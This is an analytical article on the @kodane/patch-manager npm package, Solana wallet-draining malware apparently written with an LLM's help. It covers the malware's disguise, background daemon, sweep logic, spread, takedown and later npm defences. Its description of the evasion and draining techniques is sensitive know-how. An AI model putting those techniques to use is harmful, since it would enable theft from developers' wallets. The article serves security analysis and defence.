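# The @kodane/patch-manager npm package, Solana wallet-draining malware apparently written with AI

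## What was @kodane/patch-manager, and how did it come to light?

@kodane/patch-manager was a malicious software package published on 28 July 2025 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Its author, using the account name "Kodane", presented it as a tool for managing npm's own files. Once installed, it started a hidden background program that looked for cryptocurrency wallets on the Solana blockchain and sent their contents to the attacker. The software-security firm Safety found the package, and npm marked it as malicious on 30 July, after more than 1,500 downloads. Wallet-draining malware had appeared in public code registries before, but this package drew attention because Paul McCarty, Safety's head of research, argued in *Threat actor uses AI to create a better crypto wallet drainer* (2025) that its creator had probably used AI to write it. He thought he recognised the style of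 Anthropic's Claude.

### npm and its install scripts

Most JavaScript developers build their programs partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from other people. npm's *About packages and modules* describes the simplest kind of package as a folder of code with a file named package.json that describes it. npm is both the registry that holds these packages and the command-line tool that installs them. When a developer types `npm install` and a package's name, the tool fetches that package, the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. A single command can bring in hundreds of packages from people the developer has never heard of.

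A package's author publishes each change as a new version with a new number. A project can depend on one exact version or on a range. The notation `^1.0.0`, which appears in Kodane's published install instructions, accepts version 1.0.0 and any later version below 2.0.0. A project that uses such a range can pick up an author's latest code without anyone on the project having looked at it.

Anyone can create an npm account and publish public packages for free, and no one at npm has to approve the code before it goes live. Each account comes with a "scope", a prefix that matches the user name, which explains the "@kodane/" in this package's name. According to npm's *scope* documentation, only the owner of a scope can add packages to it. The prefix therefore links the package to whoever controlled the Kodane account, but doesn't show who that was.

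Install scripts made the attack easy. In package.json, an author can name programs for npm to run at set moments, and npm's *scripts* documentation lists preinstall, install and postinstall among those that run during `npm install`. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code that must be built on the developer's machine before it will work there. But an install script has the same access to files as the person who typed the command, and in July 2025 npm ran such scripts by default, without asking. Installing a package was therefore enough to run its script, even if the developer never opened the package or used it in anything.

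That default lasted almost another year. GitHub, which runs npm, announced that install scripts would stop running automatically in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Version 12 came out in July 2026, and according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), a dependency's scripts now run only if the project has explicitly allowed them. A developer on version 12 would have had to approve Kodane's postinstall script before it could run. This protection covers only installation, however. A package can still run any code once a program loads it, and Kodane was also built to run that way.

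### Why a key is as good as the money

Solana is a blockchain, a public ledger of accounts and transfers that many computers maintain together. Its currency is SOL, and the smallest unit is the lamport, a billionth of a SOL. Each account has its own address and can hold lamports.

A Solana wallet stores the keys that prove who owns the assets, while the assets themselves stay on the blockchain, as Solana's *What is a Wallet?* explains. The public key serves as an address that the owner can give to anyone who wants to send a payment. The private key signs transactions, and the network requires a valid signature before it moves an ordinary account's funds. A signature is equally valid whether the owner or a thief produced it, so an older Solana *Wallet guide* warns that anyone who gets hold of the private key can withdraw all the wallet's tokens. A thief needs only a copy of the key. The owner's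 key still works after the theft, but the account is empty and no bank can reverse the payment.

Most people who own SOL never see their private key because a phone app or browser extension manages it for them. Developers are more exposed. They write programs that have to sign transactions without a human clicking "approve", so they often keep the key in a file. Metaplex's *Solana Basics*, a guide for developers, notes that file-based wallets store the raw key pair. Any program running under the developer's user account, including an install script, can usually read such a file. Someone trying to steal Solana keys therefore has good reason to start with a registry that delivers code straight to developers' machines.

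### The cover story

A package's public page on npm displays its README, a documentation file supplied by the author. The security firm Socket keeps its own catalogue of npm packages and archived this package's page at *@kodane/patch-manager*. Under the title "NPM Registry Cache Manager", Kodane promised "advanced license validation and registry optimization utilities for high-performance Node.js applications". Node.js is software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Kodane ended the page by assuring readers that the product was "Production Ready" and that enterprise support was available.

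This description combines functions that have little to do with each other or with managing patches, which is what the package's name suggests. A cache manager manages the copies of packages that npm keeps on a computer to avoid downloading them twice. Licence validation means checking the legal terms under which a project may use other people's code. But all of it sounds like routine maintenance, which a developer might install without much curiosity. Calling the package a cache manager also gave it an excuse for keeping files in npm's directories and running in the background.

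McCarty wrote that the documentation was professional and avoided the typical red flags that might alert developers. That is true of the top of the README but of very little below it. Further down, a section headed "Security & Stealth Features" has a table listing each file's real purpose beside its disguised name. One code sample defines a component called `EnhancedStealthWalletDrainer`. Kodane's step-by-step description of the monitoring process ends with the detection of funds and a "sweep transaction". McCarty had found almost the same phrase in the source code, in capital letters, and assured his readers that he was not making it up. Whoever wrote the README had documented the malware beneath a false introduction. The introduction could deceive only people who stopped reading after a few lines or never looked at the page, though that may include many npm users.

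The README also gets the package's name wrong. Its install command fetches @license-utils/patch-manager, which has a different scope, so a developer who copied the command would not have received Kodane's package. The same wrong name appears in the code examples and in both versions whose pages Socket archived, 1.0.12 and 1.0.15. Perhaps the author wrote the text for an earlier name and never corrected it, or planned to publish under both. Of the two names, only @kodane/patch-manager is on McCarty's list of things for victims to look for.

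### From first upload to the news

Kodane published the first version on 28 July 2025 and, by McCarty's count, 19 versions over two days. Safety's automated detection system detected the package during those two days. McCarty does not say exactly when, or whether Safety alerted npm or npm's staff found the package on their own. He puts npm's response at 4.56 pm Australian Eastern time (06:56 UTC) on 30 July.

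McCarty must have written his report very soon afterwards, although one copy on Safety's website is dated 19 September 2025. He writes that the first upload was "just two days ago" and that the attacker's server is still online. He also mentions npm's action, so he finished after the afternoon of 30 July. Another Safety page has the same text with no date, and the September date is probably from a later reposting. A reader who trusted that date would conclude that the attacker's server was still collecting reports from infected machines seven weeks after the takedown, which McCarty's text does not show.

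Press coverage followed within days. On 1 August, the security writer Pierluigi Paganini quoted Safety's report in *Malicious AI-generated npm package hits Solana users* (2025), which further confirms that the report existed by then. The Hacker News, a widely read security site, ran a longer account, and Red Hot Cyber published *"Vibe Coding" for Malware! A Malicious AI-Created Package Appears on NPM* (2025) on 3 August.

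### Where the information comes from

Almost everything known about the package goes back to two first-hand sources, McCarty's report and the README.

Safety specialises in the software supply chain, the outside code on which a company's own programs depend. McCarty ends his report by arguing that conventional vulnerability scanning comes too late to stop an attack like this, then pitching the Safety Firewall, a product that checks each package a developer requests and blocks the malicious ones. The firm stood to gain from an alarming story, and the AI angle made it a better one. This is no reason to doubt the details that other researchers could check, such as the file names, the digital fingerprints of four files or the Solana address that received the money. It is a reason to be careful with McCarty's descriptions of the malware. He calls the drainer "sophisticated" in his summary and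 again in his first paragraph, and he presents the case as a sign that AI helps attackers make "more convincing and dangerous malware". But the package's public documentation contained the words "wallet drainer", so it is weak evidence that AI makes malware more convincing.

Socket also sells protection against malicious packages, but its archive is useful because it contains the README, which Socket did not write. In it, the malware's author describes what the malware was supposed to do. The description matches McCarty's reading of the code on several specific points, including the hidden folders on Windows, macOS and Linux and the false file names. McCarty was describing code and Kodane was describing a design, so the match is some evidence that both accounts are accurate on those points. The README cannot show that the design worked, and its table of performance figures is the malware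 author's advertising.

McCarty counted 19 versions of the package, while Socket lists 20. The extra one is probably a placeholder from npm. When npm's security team removes a malicious package, it often publishes an empty version under the same name, numbered 0.0.1-security, so that nobody else can take the name and harm later users. npm's page for *@patrten/odit-id* shows that it does this for scoped packages too. Socket evidently counts these placeholders, since its page for *security-admin*, another removed package, lists one as the latest of two versions. But Socket's archived pages for Kodane's package give only the total, so the extra version could also be an upload that McCarty missed.

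The press reports add very little of their own, and some of what they add is wrong. Paganini's summary dates the takedown to 28 July, the day of the first upload, which conflicts with new versions appearing over two days. Red Hot Cyber says the malicious code disguised itself as "advanced stealth wallet emptying". That looks like a mistranslation of McCarty's "enhanced stealth wallet drainer", and it reverses his point that the code revealed its real purpose. All three outlets took the figure of more than 1,500 downloads from Safety, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

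## What did the package do on a computer that installed it?

McCarty traced the malware's steps in the code, from installation to theft. The README archived by Socket covers most of the same steps and adds details that McCarty left out and the press missed, especially about which computers had anything the malware could steal. Those details show only what Kodane intended, but the plan doesn't seem to have changed much between releases, because the README of version 1.0.12, which Socket also archived, is the same as that of 1.0.15.

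### Installation and disguise

According to McCarty, Kodane's postinstall script renamed three files called monitor, sweeper and utils and made them executable, so the operating system would let them run as programs. It put them in a folder called "registry-cache", inside a folder called "npm", in the area where each operating system keeps applications' data. The location differed between Windows, macOS and Linux, but on all three, anyone who found the folder would probably have taken it for part of npm. On Windows the script also marked the folder as hidden, so the file browser wouldn't normally show it.

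The monitor became connection-pool.js and the sweeper became transaction-cache.js. Connection pools and caches are common in business software, so few developers would find either name suspicious. Kodane's README also lists package-validator.js as "backup utilities", presumably the utils file, and package-registry.json as the malware's settings. McCarty doesn't explain what the utils file did.

Some installation steps appear only in the README. If the script couldn't write to its main folder, it was supposed to use a second one inside npm's cache. Kodane preferred the main folder because a developer might delete the malware by clearing the npm cache. The script was also supposed to suppress its errors so that `npm install` would finish normally even if the malware failed to install.

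Another step, which only the README describes, affects who could lose money because it ties the malware to a single project. npm puts a project's packages in a folder called node_modules inside that project. The script was supposed to work up from there to the project's main folder and record that folder's location in the malware's settings file.

### The background process

McCarty saw in the code that the script then started connection-pool.js as a detached process, which can keep running after the installation finishes. It became a daemon, a program that runs in the background without a window. According to the README, it appeared in the computer's list of running processes as "npm-registry-cache". A lock file, which marks a program as already running, prevented a second daemon from starting.

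McCarty describes the detached process as a way to gain persistence. In security writing, "persistence" often means that malware comes back after a reboot, which detaching a process doesn't achieve. According to Kodane's README, the operating system kills the daemon when the computer restarts, and a new one starts only when the user next runs a program that contains the package. If no program on the computer ever loaded the package, the malware's files would have stayed on the disk after a reboot, but neither account describes anything other than another installation that would have run them again.

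The daemon connected to the attacker's command-and-control server, the computer that infected machines report to. The server was on Railway, a commercial hosting service. McCarty found that the daemon generated an identifier for the infected computer and sent it to the server. The README doesn't mention the server, so his analysis is the only source for this step.

The attacker seems to have used the server mainly to keep track of victims. The script that moved the money communicated directly with the Solana network and already contained the destination address. Nothing in McCarty's account suggests that the script needed authorization from the server. He could open the server's log without a password and saw several "funding events" in it.

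### The wallets.txt file

McCarty writes that when connection-pool.js found a wallet file, it passed the file to transaction-cache.js, which drained the wallet. He doesn't name the file or say where the daemon looked for it. The Hacker News reported that the malware would "scan the system" for a wallet file, which suggests a search of the whole computer.

Kodane's README describes a much narrower process, in which the daemon watched only the project folder recorded during installation for a file called wallets.txt. When the file appeared, the daemon read the list of wallets in it and subscribed to updates about their balances over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the server can send updates immediately. The daemon carried out a "sweep transaction" only when one of the wallets received money, and then it kept watching. An owner who topped up an emptied wallet would presumably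 have lost the new money as well.

The "funding events" in the server's log fit this description, since they suggest that the malware did react to incoming payments. But the README is the only source for the file's name and location.

If the README is right, a computer without a wallets.txt file in that folder had nothing for the malware to take. Even if the daemon ran for weeks, it would never touch a funded Solana wallet stored elsewhere on the disk. This would be an odd design for a thief who wanted to rob any developer who installed the package. JFrog's *Solana FakeFix* describes a later campaign of 25 malicious packages. Code from that campaign checked the usual locations of Solana key files and also looked for the keys and passwords that developers use to log in to servers and cloud accounts. Kodane's README mentions none of those places.

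The README is misleading about what wallets.txt contained. It refers to reading "wallet addresses", but the daemon couldn't have transferred funds without the private keys as well. So the file must have held private keys, unless the malware got them from somewhere neither McCarty nor Kodane mentions. The file didn't need to list the addresses separately, because a program can work out a wallet's address from its private key.

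### How much a sweep took

The script transaction-cache.js connected to the Solana network through an RPC endpoint, a server that passes on a program's requests. McCarty found only one endpoint written into the code, although the README describes several, with automatic switching if one fails. Other features in the README may not have existed either. The script checked what was in the wallet and sent most of it to one Solana address, also written into the code. McCarty noticed that it left enough to pay the transfer fee.

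The README describes a larger reserve, made up of the transaction fee, the minimum balance that Solana requires an account to hold, and a "15% safety buffer". These figures allow an estimate of what a victim would have lost.

Suppose that an empty wallet received 1 SOL, or 1,000,000,000 lamports, in July 2025. Solana's *Accounts* gives the minimum balance as the size of the account's data in bytes plus 128, multiplied by 3,480 lamports per byte per year and then by two years. A plain wallet stores no data, so its minimum was:

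(0 + 128) × 3,480 × 2 = 890,880 lamports

Gem Wallet, a wallet app, gives the same figure in its help pages. Solana's *Fees* lists a base fee of 5,000 lamports per signature, and a transfer out of one wallet needs only the signature made with that wallet's key. A sender can also pay a priority fee, but Solana's *Fee Structure* lists it as zero by default.

Kodane didn't spell out how the 15% buffer applied. If it was added to the minimum balance and the fee together, the script would have held back:

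(890,880 + 5,000) × 1.15 = 1,030,262 lamports

and the attacker would have received:

1,000,000,000 − 1,030,262 = 998,969,738 lamports

That is about 0.999 SOL. After the network fee, the owner would have had 1,025,262 lamports left, about a thousandth of a SOL. If the buffer applied only to the minimum balance, the attacker would have gained another 750 lamports, a negligible amount.

The example leaves out the tips that, according to the README, the script paid through Jito, a service that Solana users pay to get their transactions handled ahead of others or protected from interference. The README doesn't give the size of the tips. The minimum balance has also fallen since 2025, so the same script would now leave a little less behind. Solana Foundation's *Reduced Rent* (2026) sets out a plan to cut the minimum by 90% in five steps, and Solana Compass' *SIMD-0437 Step 1 Goes Live on Solana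 Mainnet* dates the first cut to 3 September 2026.

The Hacker News was therefore wrong to report that the malware drained "all funds", though a victim could lose 99.9% of the money. The thief didn't need to leave the minimum balance, which Solana's *Account Structure* describes as a refundable deposit that the holder gets back when the account closes. A script that held back only the 5,000-lamport fee, which is all that McCarty mentions, could have taken 999,995,000 lamports and left the owner with nothing after the fee.

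The reserve mattered more for small wallets. Kodane set a "funding threshold" of 0.001 SOL, apparently the smallest amount that would trigger a sweep. That is 1,000,000 lamports, slightly less than the reserve in the example, so a wallet with exactly that much would have met the threshold but had nothing for the script to take. The README also describes combining up to 25 wallets in one transaction to make larger thefts quicker.

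All of these figures are for SOL. Solana wallets can also hold other currencies, such as the dollar-linked USDC, in separate token accounts. McCarty writes that the script sent "crypto assets" to the attacker, which could include these other currencies, but the README describes only the theft of SOL.

### The "target application"

Kodane's README also describes a way to start the malware without the postinstall script. It refers several times to a "target application", a program whose developer would list the package as a dependency and add one line of code. That line would load the package and call a function with the harmless-sounding name "optimize".

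The function checked the lock file to see whether the daemon was running. If it was, the function made sure that it was watching the right project. If the daemon wasn't running, the function started a new one, and if that failed, it ran the sweeper directly. The daemon would have kept running after the user closed the application. If the user restarted the computer, opening the application again would have brought the daemon back.

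Blocking install scripts, as npm version 12 does by default, would not have stopped the package's code from running when a program loaded it. JFrog found both methods in the later campaign, where the npm packages ran their code during installation and the Python packages ran theirs as soon as a program imported them. If Kodane's postinstall script had not run, it would not have created the disguised copies or the settings file. The README allows for such failures with default settings and the option of running the sweeper directly. McCarty doesn't discuss this part of the package, so there is no independent confirmation that it worked.

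It is unclear who would have added that line of code. The design makes more sense if Kodane had in mind a particular cryptocurrency program that created wallets, saved their keys in wallets.txt and then had the user put money into them, because the daemon waited for those events in that order. The line could also have been part of the cover story, an instruction for developers who believed they were installing a cache manager, but most of them would have had no wallets.txt file, and Kodane would have gained nothing from them.

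Some real programs work roughly like this. Ecosyste.ms' *Pumpfun Bundler Bot V2.1.0* lists a trading bot for Pump.fun, a site where people launch and trade new tokens. The bot creates 20 wallets, sends SOL to them from a main wallet and uses each of them to buy tokens. It has no known link to Kodane and only shows why a thief might expect to find a group of new wallets that would soon hold money. People who run bots also tend to keep private keys where software can reach them. CNCF TAG Security's *Solana Web3.js* reports that when an attacker added malicious code to Solana's own JavaScript library, the people and companies hit hardest were those running bots with private keys on their servers.

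The attacker could have published such a bot with @kodane/patch-manager among its dependencies. Anyone who installed the bot would then have installed the malware too, without choosing the package or seeing its npm page. That might be why Kodane did so little to keep the malware's purpose out of the README. The version range in the README's instructions would also have let new copies of the bot install the latest version of the malware without any change to the bot.

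Another attacker had used this method weeks earlier. ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* (2025) reports that a victim contacted the blockchain-security firm SlowMist on 2 July 2025 after running what looked like an open-source Solana trading bot from GitHub. SlowMist found that a malicious dependency had exposed the wallet's private keys. McCarty may have had something similar in mind when he wrote that Kodane's drainer was meant to steal from developers "and their applications' users", though he doesn't explain how it would have reached those users.

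Nobody has publicly identified a bait program, and its existence is still an inference. "Target" may just have been Kodane's word for whatever project the package ended up in, since the postinstall script was supposed to find that project automatically. Or Kodane may have planned a bait program but not finished it before npm removed the package.

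## How far did it spread, and what did its removal stop?

The only figure for how far the package spread is Safety's count of more than 1,500 downloads, which several news reports described as 1,500 victims. But npm counts a download whenever its servers send out a copy of a package, even to a machine that never installs it, so automated systems could account for all of the downloads. The log on the attacker's server is better evidence of infections, and McCarty found two machines in it.

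### What npm counts

According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, npm counts a download each time it successfully delivers a package's tarball, the compressed file containing its code. The total therefore includes downloads by build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, by mirrors, which keep their own copies of packages, and by robots that fetch every package on npm to analyse it. npm doesn't try to filter these out, and it tells package authors that the count is "definitely not the same" as a number of users.

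Kodane's postinstall script ran only when someone installed the package, so downloading the tarball didn't trigger it. Mirrors just store the package. Some security scanners install suspicious packages to see what they do, but in an isolated environment where there is normally no money to steal.

The count can also miss installations. When a developer reinstalls the same version, npm usually uses the copy cached on their computer, and downloads from a mirror don't appear in npm's figures at all. *AI-Generated npm Wallet Drainer Exposes Supply Chain Catastrophe* argues that the downloads "probably represent a fraction of actual infections". That seems unlikely here, because a cached copy is reinstalled on a computer that has already downloaded the package, and a two-day-old package by an unknown author had little time to spread through mirrors.

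The number of versions matters more. A mirror fetches each version once, usually on the day it comes out, so every new version sets off another round of automatic downloads. The average for Kodane's 19 versions was:

1,500 ÷ 19 ≈ 79 downloads per version

In *npx Confusion*, a study for the security firm Aikido, Charlie Eriksen estimates that each new version of a package gets 60 to 100 automatic downloads. Aikido had registered 128 package names that other people's instructions or code mentioned but nobody had published. Eriksen needed the estimate to work out how many of the resulting 121,539 downloads came from real use. He doesn't explain how he arrived at it, but it fits his least popular packages, five of which had between 83 and 106 downloads each after up to seven months on npm.

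*Download pumping*, from another security company, Tenable, reports a direct test in which researchers published three packages of their own and released many versions of each. In the first package, they changed only the version number. The second had a postinstall script that stayed the same, and the third had one that changed with every version, which the researchers expected to attract more security scanning. The packages averaged 135.55, 141.91 and 158.16 downloads per version, respectively. Kodane's package also had a postinstall script, so the second figure is probably the closest match, or the third if Kodane kept editing the script.

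Tenable also describes a real malicious package, ambar-src. Its makers released 428 harmless versions in two hours to make it look popular and well maintained, then waited three days before adding the malware. By then it had more than 30,000 downloads, or about 70 per version, which is well below the rate in Tenable's tests and close to Kodane's 79.

| Basis for the estimate | Downloads per version | Over 19 versions |
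|---|---|---|
| Eriksen, low end | 60 | 1,140 |
| Tenable, ambar-src | about 70 | about 1,330 |
| Eriksen, high end | 100 | 1,900 |
| Tenable, no script | 135.55 | about 2,575 |
| Tenable, unchanged script | 141.91 | about 2,700 |
| Tenable, changing script | 158.16 | about 3,000 |

Both firms published their figures in 2026, when more scanners may have been checking npm packages than in July 2025. Kodane's last versions may also have been online for only a few hours before the takedown, which would have kept their download counts low. So subtracting the table's figures from Kodane's total can't give the number of victims. If each version had 60 automatic downloads, about 360 of the 1,500 downloads would have come from people and their build servers, and some of those could be the same computer downloading several versions. If each had 79 or more, automatic downloads would account for the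 whole total. The download count is therefore consistent with a few hundred real installations or with none.

McCarty had reason to be careful with Kodane's download count. In April 2025, his *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* described ten malicious packages from one publisher. One showed about 4.5 million downloads in a week, which he suspected the attacker had faked, while the next most popular had 142. He warned that a high count didn't make a package legitimate. Three months later, he reported Kodane's 1,500 downloads without discussing what they might consist of. There is no sign that Kodane was trying to inflate the count, though, and releasing nineteen versions in two days looks more like someone fixing bugs.

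### Two machines in the log

The "funding events" that McCarty saw in the server's open log were from the day he wrote his report. The attacker had been clearing the log throughout that day, and since the last clearing it had recorded two infected computers, with the identifiers SmFtZXNz and bG9jYWxo. This count covers only part of one day, so other machines may have appeared earlier.

The random-looking identifiers are text encoded in Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. They decode to "Jamess" and "localh", which both look like the beginning of a computer's name. The malware presumably encoded the name and kept only the first eight characters of the result. The second name is probably "localhost", a computer's standard name for itself. The first would fit a Mac whose owner is called James, since macOS drops the apostrophe when it turns "James's MacBook Pro" into a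 network name.

The identifier may not have been unique, although McCarty calls it that. If it contained only the first six letters of the computer's name, every infected machine called localhost would have had the same one, and a single log entry could represent several computers.

It could also stand for the attacker's own machine. Kodane must have been running the malware somewhere while releasing a new version every two or three hours, and the README archived by Socket includes instructions for installing the package locally as a test. A security researcher's test machine would also have reported to the server. The funding events don't settle the matter, because the obvious way to test a drainer is to put a little SOL in a wallet and see whether it disappears. The repeated clearing of the log fits testing at least as well as concealment, since someone who wanted to hide the log could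 have put a password on it.

Some press coverage claimed more than this thin evidence supports. The Hacker News gave the correct download count in its text and mentioned the two machines, but most readers would take its headline, *AI-Generated Malicious npm Package Drains Solana Funds from 1,500+ Before Takedown* (2025), to mean that 1,500 people were robbed. Paganini wrote of "over 1,500 infected users". *AI-Generated npm Wallet Drainer Exposes Supply Chain Catastrophe* says the package infected 1,566 machines, although it also mentions the two on the server. The 1,566 is probably the exact download count that Safety rounded down.

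### Whether anyone lost money

If Kodane's README is accurate, the malware could steal money from an infected computer only if the right folder held a wallets.txt file and one of the wallets listed there received a payment. In that case, the number of people who lost money must be smaller than the number of infected computers, unless several people kept wallets on the same computer.

The evidence for actual thefts is the activity at the Solana address written into the drainer. McCarty looked up the address on the blockchain, saw "a lot of activity", and wrote that "the assumption" was that much of it came from wallets this package had compromised. He didn't trace the payments or give an amount, and nobody else appears to have published a trace. No victim has come forward publicly. Some thefts may well have happened, but nobody has confirmed any loss.

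The attacker may also have used the address for ordinary trading, tests or money from other thefts. The blockchain is public, so an investigator could still check where the payments came from. Payments from before 28 July 2025 couldn't have come from this package, unless Kodane had already distributed the code in some other way. For later payments, the investigator could look at the wallets that sent them. A drained wallet should have received money and lost nearly all of it within seconds. If the script kept back the reserve described in the README, each theft would also have left about 0.001 SOL behind. A test wallet set up by Kodane would show the same pattern, so the investigator would also have to find out where the wallet's money came from.

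### What the takedown ended

After npm marked the package as malicious at 06:56 UTC on 30 July, developers could no longer get the malware from npm itself. If npm replaced the package with its usual empty placeholder, version 0.0.1-security, a project that required `^1.0.0` would have got an error because no version in that range was left. A bait program that depended on the package would then have stopped installing properly for new victims.

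Some downloads continued after the removal. Socket's archived pages from that period show 9 downloads a week on one version's page and 8 on another's, most likely from robots and mirrors fetching the placeholder.

The removal did nothing for computers that already had the malware. A running daemon didn't need npm, so it would have kept running. Uninstalling the package wouldn't have removed the malware either, because the postinstall script had put copies in a folder outside the project. A victim had to find and delete those copies, stop the daemon and, to be safe, move any money to a wallet with a new private key. McCarty's report gives the folder's location on each operating system but has no instructions for cleaning up.

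Copies of the package also survived. npm says that mirrors immediately copy each new package to dozens of servers around the world that it doesn't control. It gives this as one reason it stopped letting authors overwrite a published version, since overwriting had given them a false sense that the old code was gone. A mirror that didn't also remove Kodane's package could have kept supplying it, and a developer who had installed it once might have been able to reinstall it from their computer's cache.

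The attacker's server was also outside npm's control, and it was still online when McCarty wrote. *AI-Generated npm Wallet Drainer Exposes Supply Chain Catastrophe* implies that someone later shut it down, but gives no date or source. Shutting it down might not have stopped the thefts, because the drainer sent its transactions directly to the Solana network.

The drainer's connection to that network was more vulnerable. The only RPC endpoint McCarty found in the code belonged to Helius, a company that provides access to Solana, and the endpoint's address included an access key. If that was the only endpoint, Helius could have disabled every copy of the drainer at once by cancelling the key. McCarty doesn't say whether he contacted Helius, and it isn't publicly known whether Helius cancelled the key.

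### Would later defences have stopped it?

npm is much stricter now than it was in July 2025. The change most relevant to Kodane's package is the block on install scripts in npm 12. Even when a developer approves a script, npm by default records the approval only for that exact version, according to npm's *Config*, the documentation of npm's settings. Someone who had approved Kodane's script in one version would have had to approve it again in the next, a few hours later.

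Developers could already block install scripts in 2025. pnpm, an alternative tool that installs packages from the same registry, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in version 10, released on 7 January 2025 according to blog.stephane-robert.info. npm also had a setting that turned install scripts off, but developers had to enable it themselves, and it broke packages that needed their scripts.

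A minimum package age offers a different kind of protection by making the installer ignore any version published within the last few days, in the hope that someone will find any malware first. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reported in February that npm had added such a setting, but npm's documentation shows that it is still off by default. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* lists a default wait of one day for two other installers, pnpm 11 and recent versions of Yarn.

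A one-day wait would have been too short to block all 19 versions. If McCarty's date for the first upload is in UTC, that version was online for 31 to 55 hours before the takedown, so a tool with a one-day wait would have started accepting it on 29 July, while it was still available. A three-day wait would have blocked every version, whatever time zone the date refers to. Tenable recommends three to four days, and Dependabot, GitHub's automatic dependency updater, made three days its default in August 2026 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*).

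Safety's automated scanning found the malware and would have done so even if every developer had been waiting, so the common worry that such delays only work if other people install the package first and get hurt doesn't apply here. The delay can fail in other ways. In an earlier roundup, Nesbitt describes a developer who had set a minimum age but was using a version of pnpm too old to support the setting. It ignored the setting without a warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they find an unrecognised setting.

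npm has also begun checking packages itself before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced the change on 28 July 2026, a year to the day after Kodane's first upload. The scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Kodane's package would have been a fairly easy test, with "wallet drainer" written in its code. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* is sceptical of the system in general. It argues that people couldn't review hundreds of detections a day at that speed, so software must now be making the decision to block, which npm had said in April was too risky because of false alarms. But that is mainly a worry about harmless packages, and npm can still send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

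Attackers have ways around the block on install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that posed as a tool for sorting and indexing data. It had no malicious install script, and the malware started when a program used the package to store an item. The campaign may have earned its operators 109 ether, worth about €231,000. The security firm Checkmarx, which analysed the package, sees it as a response to npm's new rules. That is possible, but the timing is tight, because the package first appeared on 18 June 2026, nine days after GitHub announced the change and about three weeks before npm 12 came out. The method was also older than the rules, since Kodane's README had already described starting the malware from a line in another program.

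## Did an AI write it, and who was behind it?

An LLM probably wrote the README and at least some of the code. The evidence that the LLM was Claude is much weaker, and there is little sign that AI made the malware more effective. McCarty doesn't distinguish between these claims, and his certainty varies. He writes that the package's creator "probably used AI" for the documentation, but his summary calls the whole package "AI-generated". He also heads each of his five clues, including those about the source code, "Clue that AI wrote this". The Hacker News reported as fact that AI had generated the package.

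### McCarty's five clues

McCarty first points to emojis in the source code. He says no developer he knows puts them there "unless they are 14", while Claude does it every time he uses it. Many human programmers do, however, put ticks and warning signs in the messages their programs print. Emojis elsewhere in the code would be more unusual, but he doesn't say how many he found.

His next clue, the weakest of the five, is the large number of calls to console.log, the JavaScript command that prints a message to the screen. Programmers constantly use console.log to find bugs and often forget to remove it, and Kodane was releasing a new version every few hours. According to the README that Socket archived, the messages appeared only in a debug mode, but a careful human would also set them up that way.

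The comments are better evidence. Each of the four malicious files opens with a detailed description in good English, and all four descriptions follow the same pattern. Some companies require a standard header on every file, so McCarty goes too far in calling such comments "totally unlike real comments made by humans". But a thief has no such requirement to meet, and has good reason not to explain the code to strangers.

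McCarty also recognised "classic Claude style" in the README's consistent layout and many code samples. His last clue is the word "Enhanced". He writes that when he asks Claude to change a file, it names the new one "Enhanced" followed by the old name. The malware's files had plain names such as monitor and sweeper, but two of the four components shown in the README are `EnhancedStealthWalletDrainer` and `EnhancedLicensePatchManager`. An LLM reworking an earlier wallet drainer could have produced those names, but so could a person familiar with the language of software marketing.

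All of this rests on McCarty's experience rather than measurements, and he compared Claude only with human programmers. To single out Claude, he needed habits that are more common in its output than in other LLMs', but he attributes the comments and console messages to AI tools in general. The clues also overlap, because heavy commenting, chatty messages and a long README are all forms of over-explaining, and one talkative programmer could produce all three. Still, over-explained malware is unusual enough that an LLM is the more likely author.

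### A README that nobody checked

All 13 main headings in the README start with an emoji. This supports McCarty's view a little, although people did this before LLMs could write READMEs.

A better clue is that the README reads like a programmer's report to a client. It has passages headed "Design Rationale" and "Technical Decisions", and a table of rejected designs, including one rejected because its folder would be "Visible to users". Another table promises "Maximum stealth both ways". Victims don't need this information, and it is strange to find it in documentation that McCarty praised for avoiding red flags. A coding assistant produces roughly this kind of report when a user asks it to document a project, and Kodane may have published the result without reading it. But a human programmer working for Kodane could have written the same report.

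The README's install command gives the wrong package name, @license-utils/patch-manager, which also suggests that nobody read the README. Its test instructions start in a folder called "license-patch-package", and it never mentions "kodane". Someone seems to have built the whole project under a licence-related name and changed it only when publishing.

Several of the README's statements are wrong or contradict each other:

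- One line promises that "All functions have enterprise software naming", to make the code look legitimate. The functions and components in the samples have names like `initializeEnhancedStealth` and `EnhancedStealthWalletDrainer`.
- The performance table has a target of reconnecting in under 30 seconds. It marks the target as achieved, with waits of up to 60 seconds.
- The design principles require the malware to survive reboots, but the README also states that a reboot kills the daemon. The contradiction is only partial, because the target application can start a new one.
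- The sample settings file contains the timestamp 1640995200000. Counted in milliseconds from the start of 1970, that is exactly midnight UTC on 1 January 2022, three and a half years before the package existed. Whoever wrote the sample made the number up or copied it from somewhere else.

The clearest error is the promise to empty up to 25 wallets in one transaction. Solana's documentation limits a standard transaction to 1,232 bytes, including its signatures. Each signature takes 64 bytes, and every wallet that sends SOL must sign. The signatures alone would therefore need:

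25 × 64 = 1,600 bytes

Each wallet also needs 32 bytes for its address and 17 for the instruction to transfer its money. The other parts of the transaction, including the thief's address, take 102 bytes. The most wallets that could fit is:

(1,232 − 102) ÷ (64 + 32 + 17) = 10

If the same transaction also paid a Jito tip, the limit would be nine. Solana Foundation's *Larger Transaction Sizes* (2026) dates Solana's later increase in transaction size to 15 September 2026. The README gives the correct limit for 2025, 1,232 bytes, so its author had both numbers and didn't compare them. The malware might still have worked, because the README also describes fitting each batch to the limit, and the code may have split large groups of wallets.

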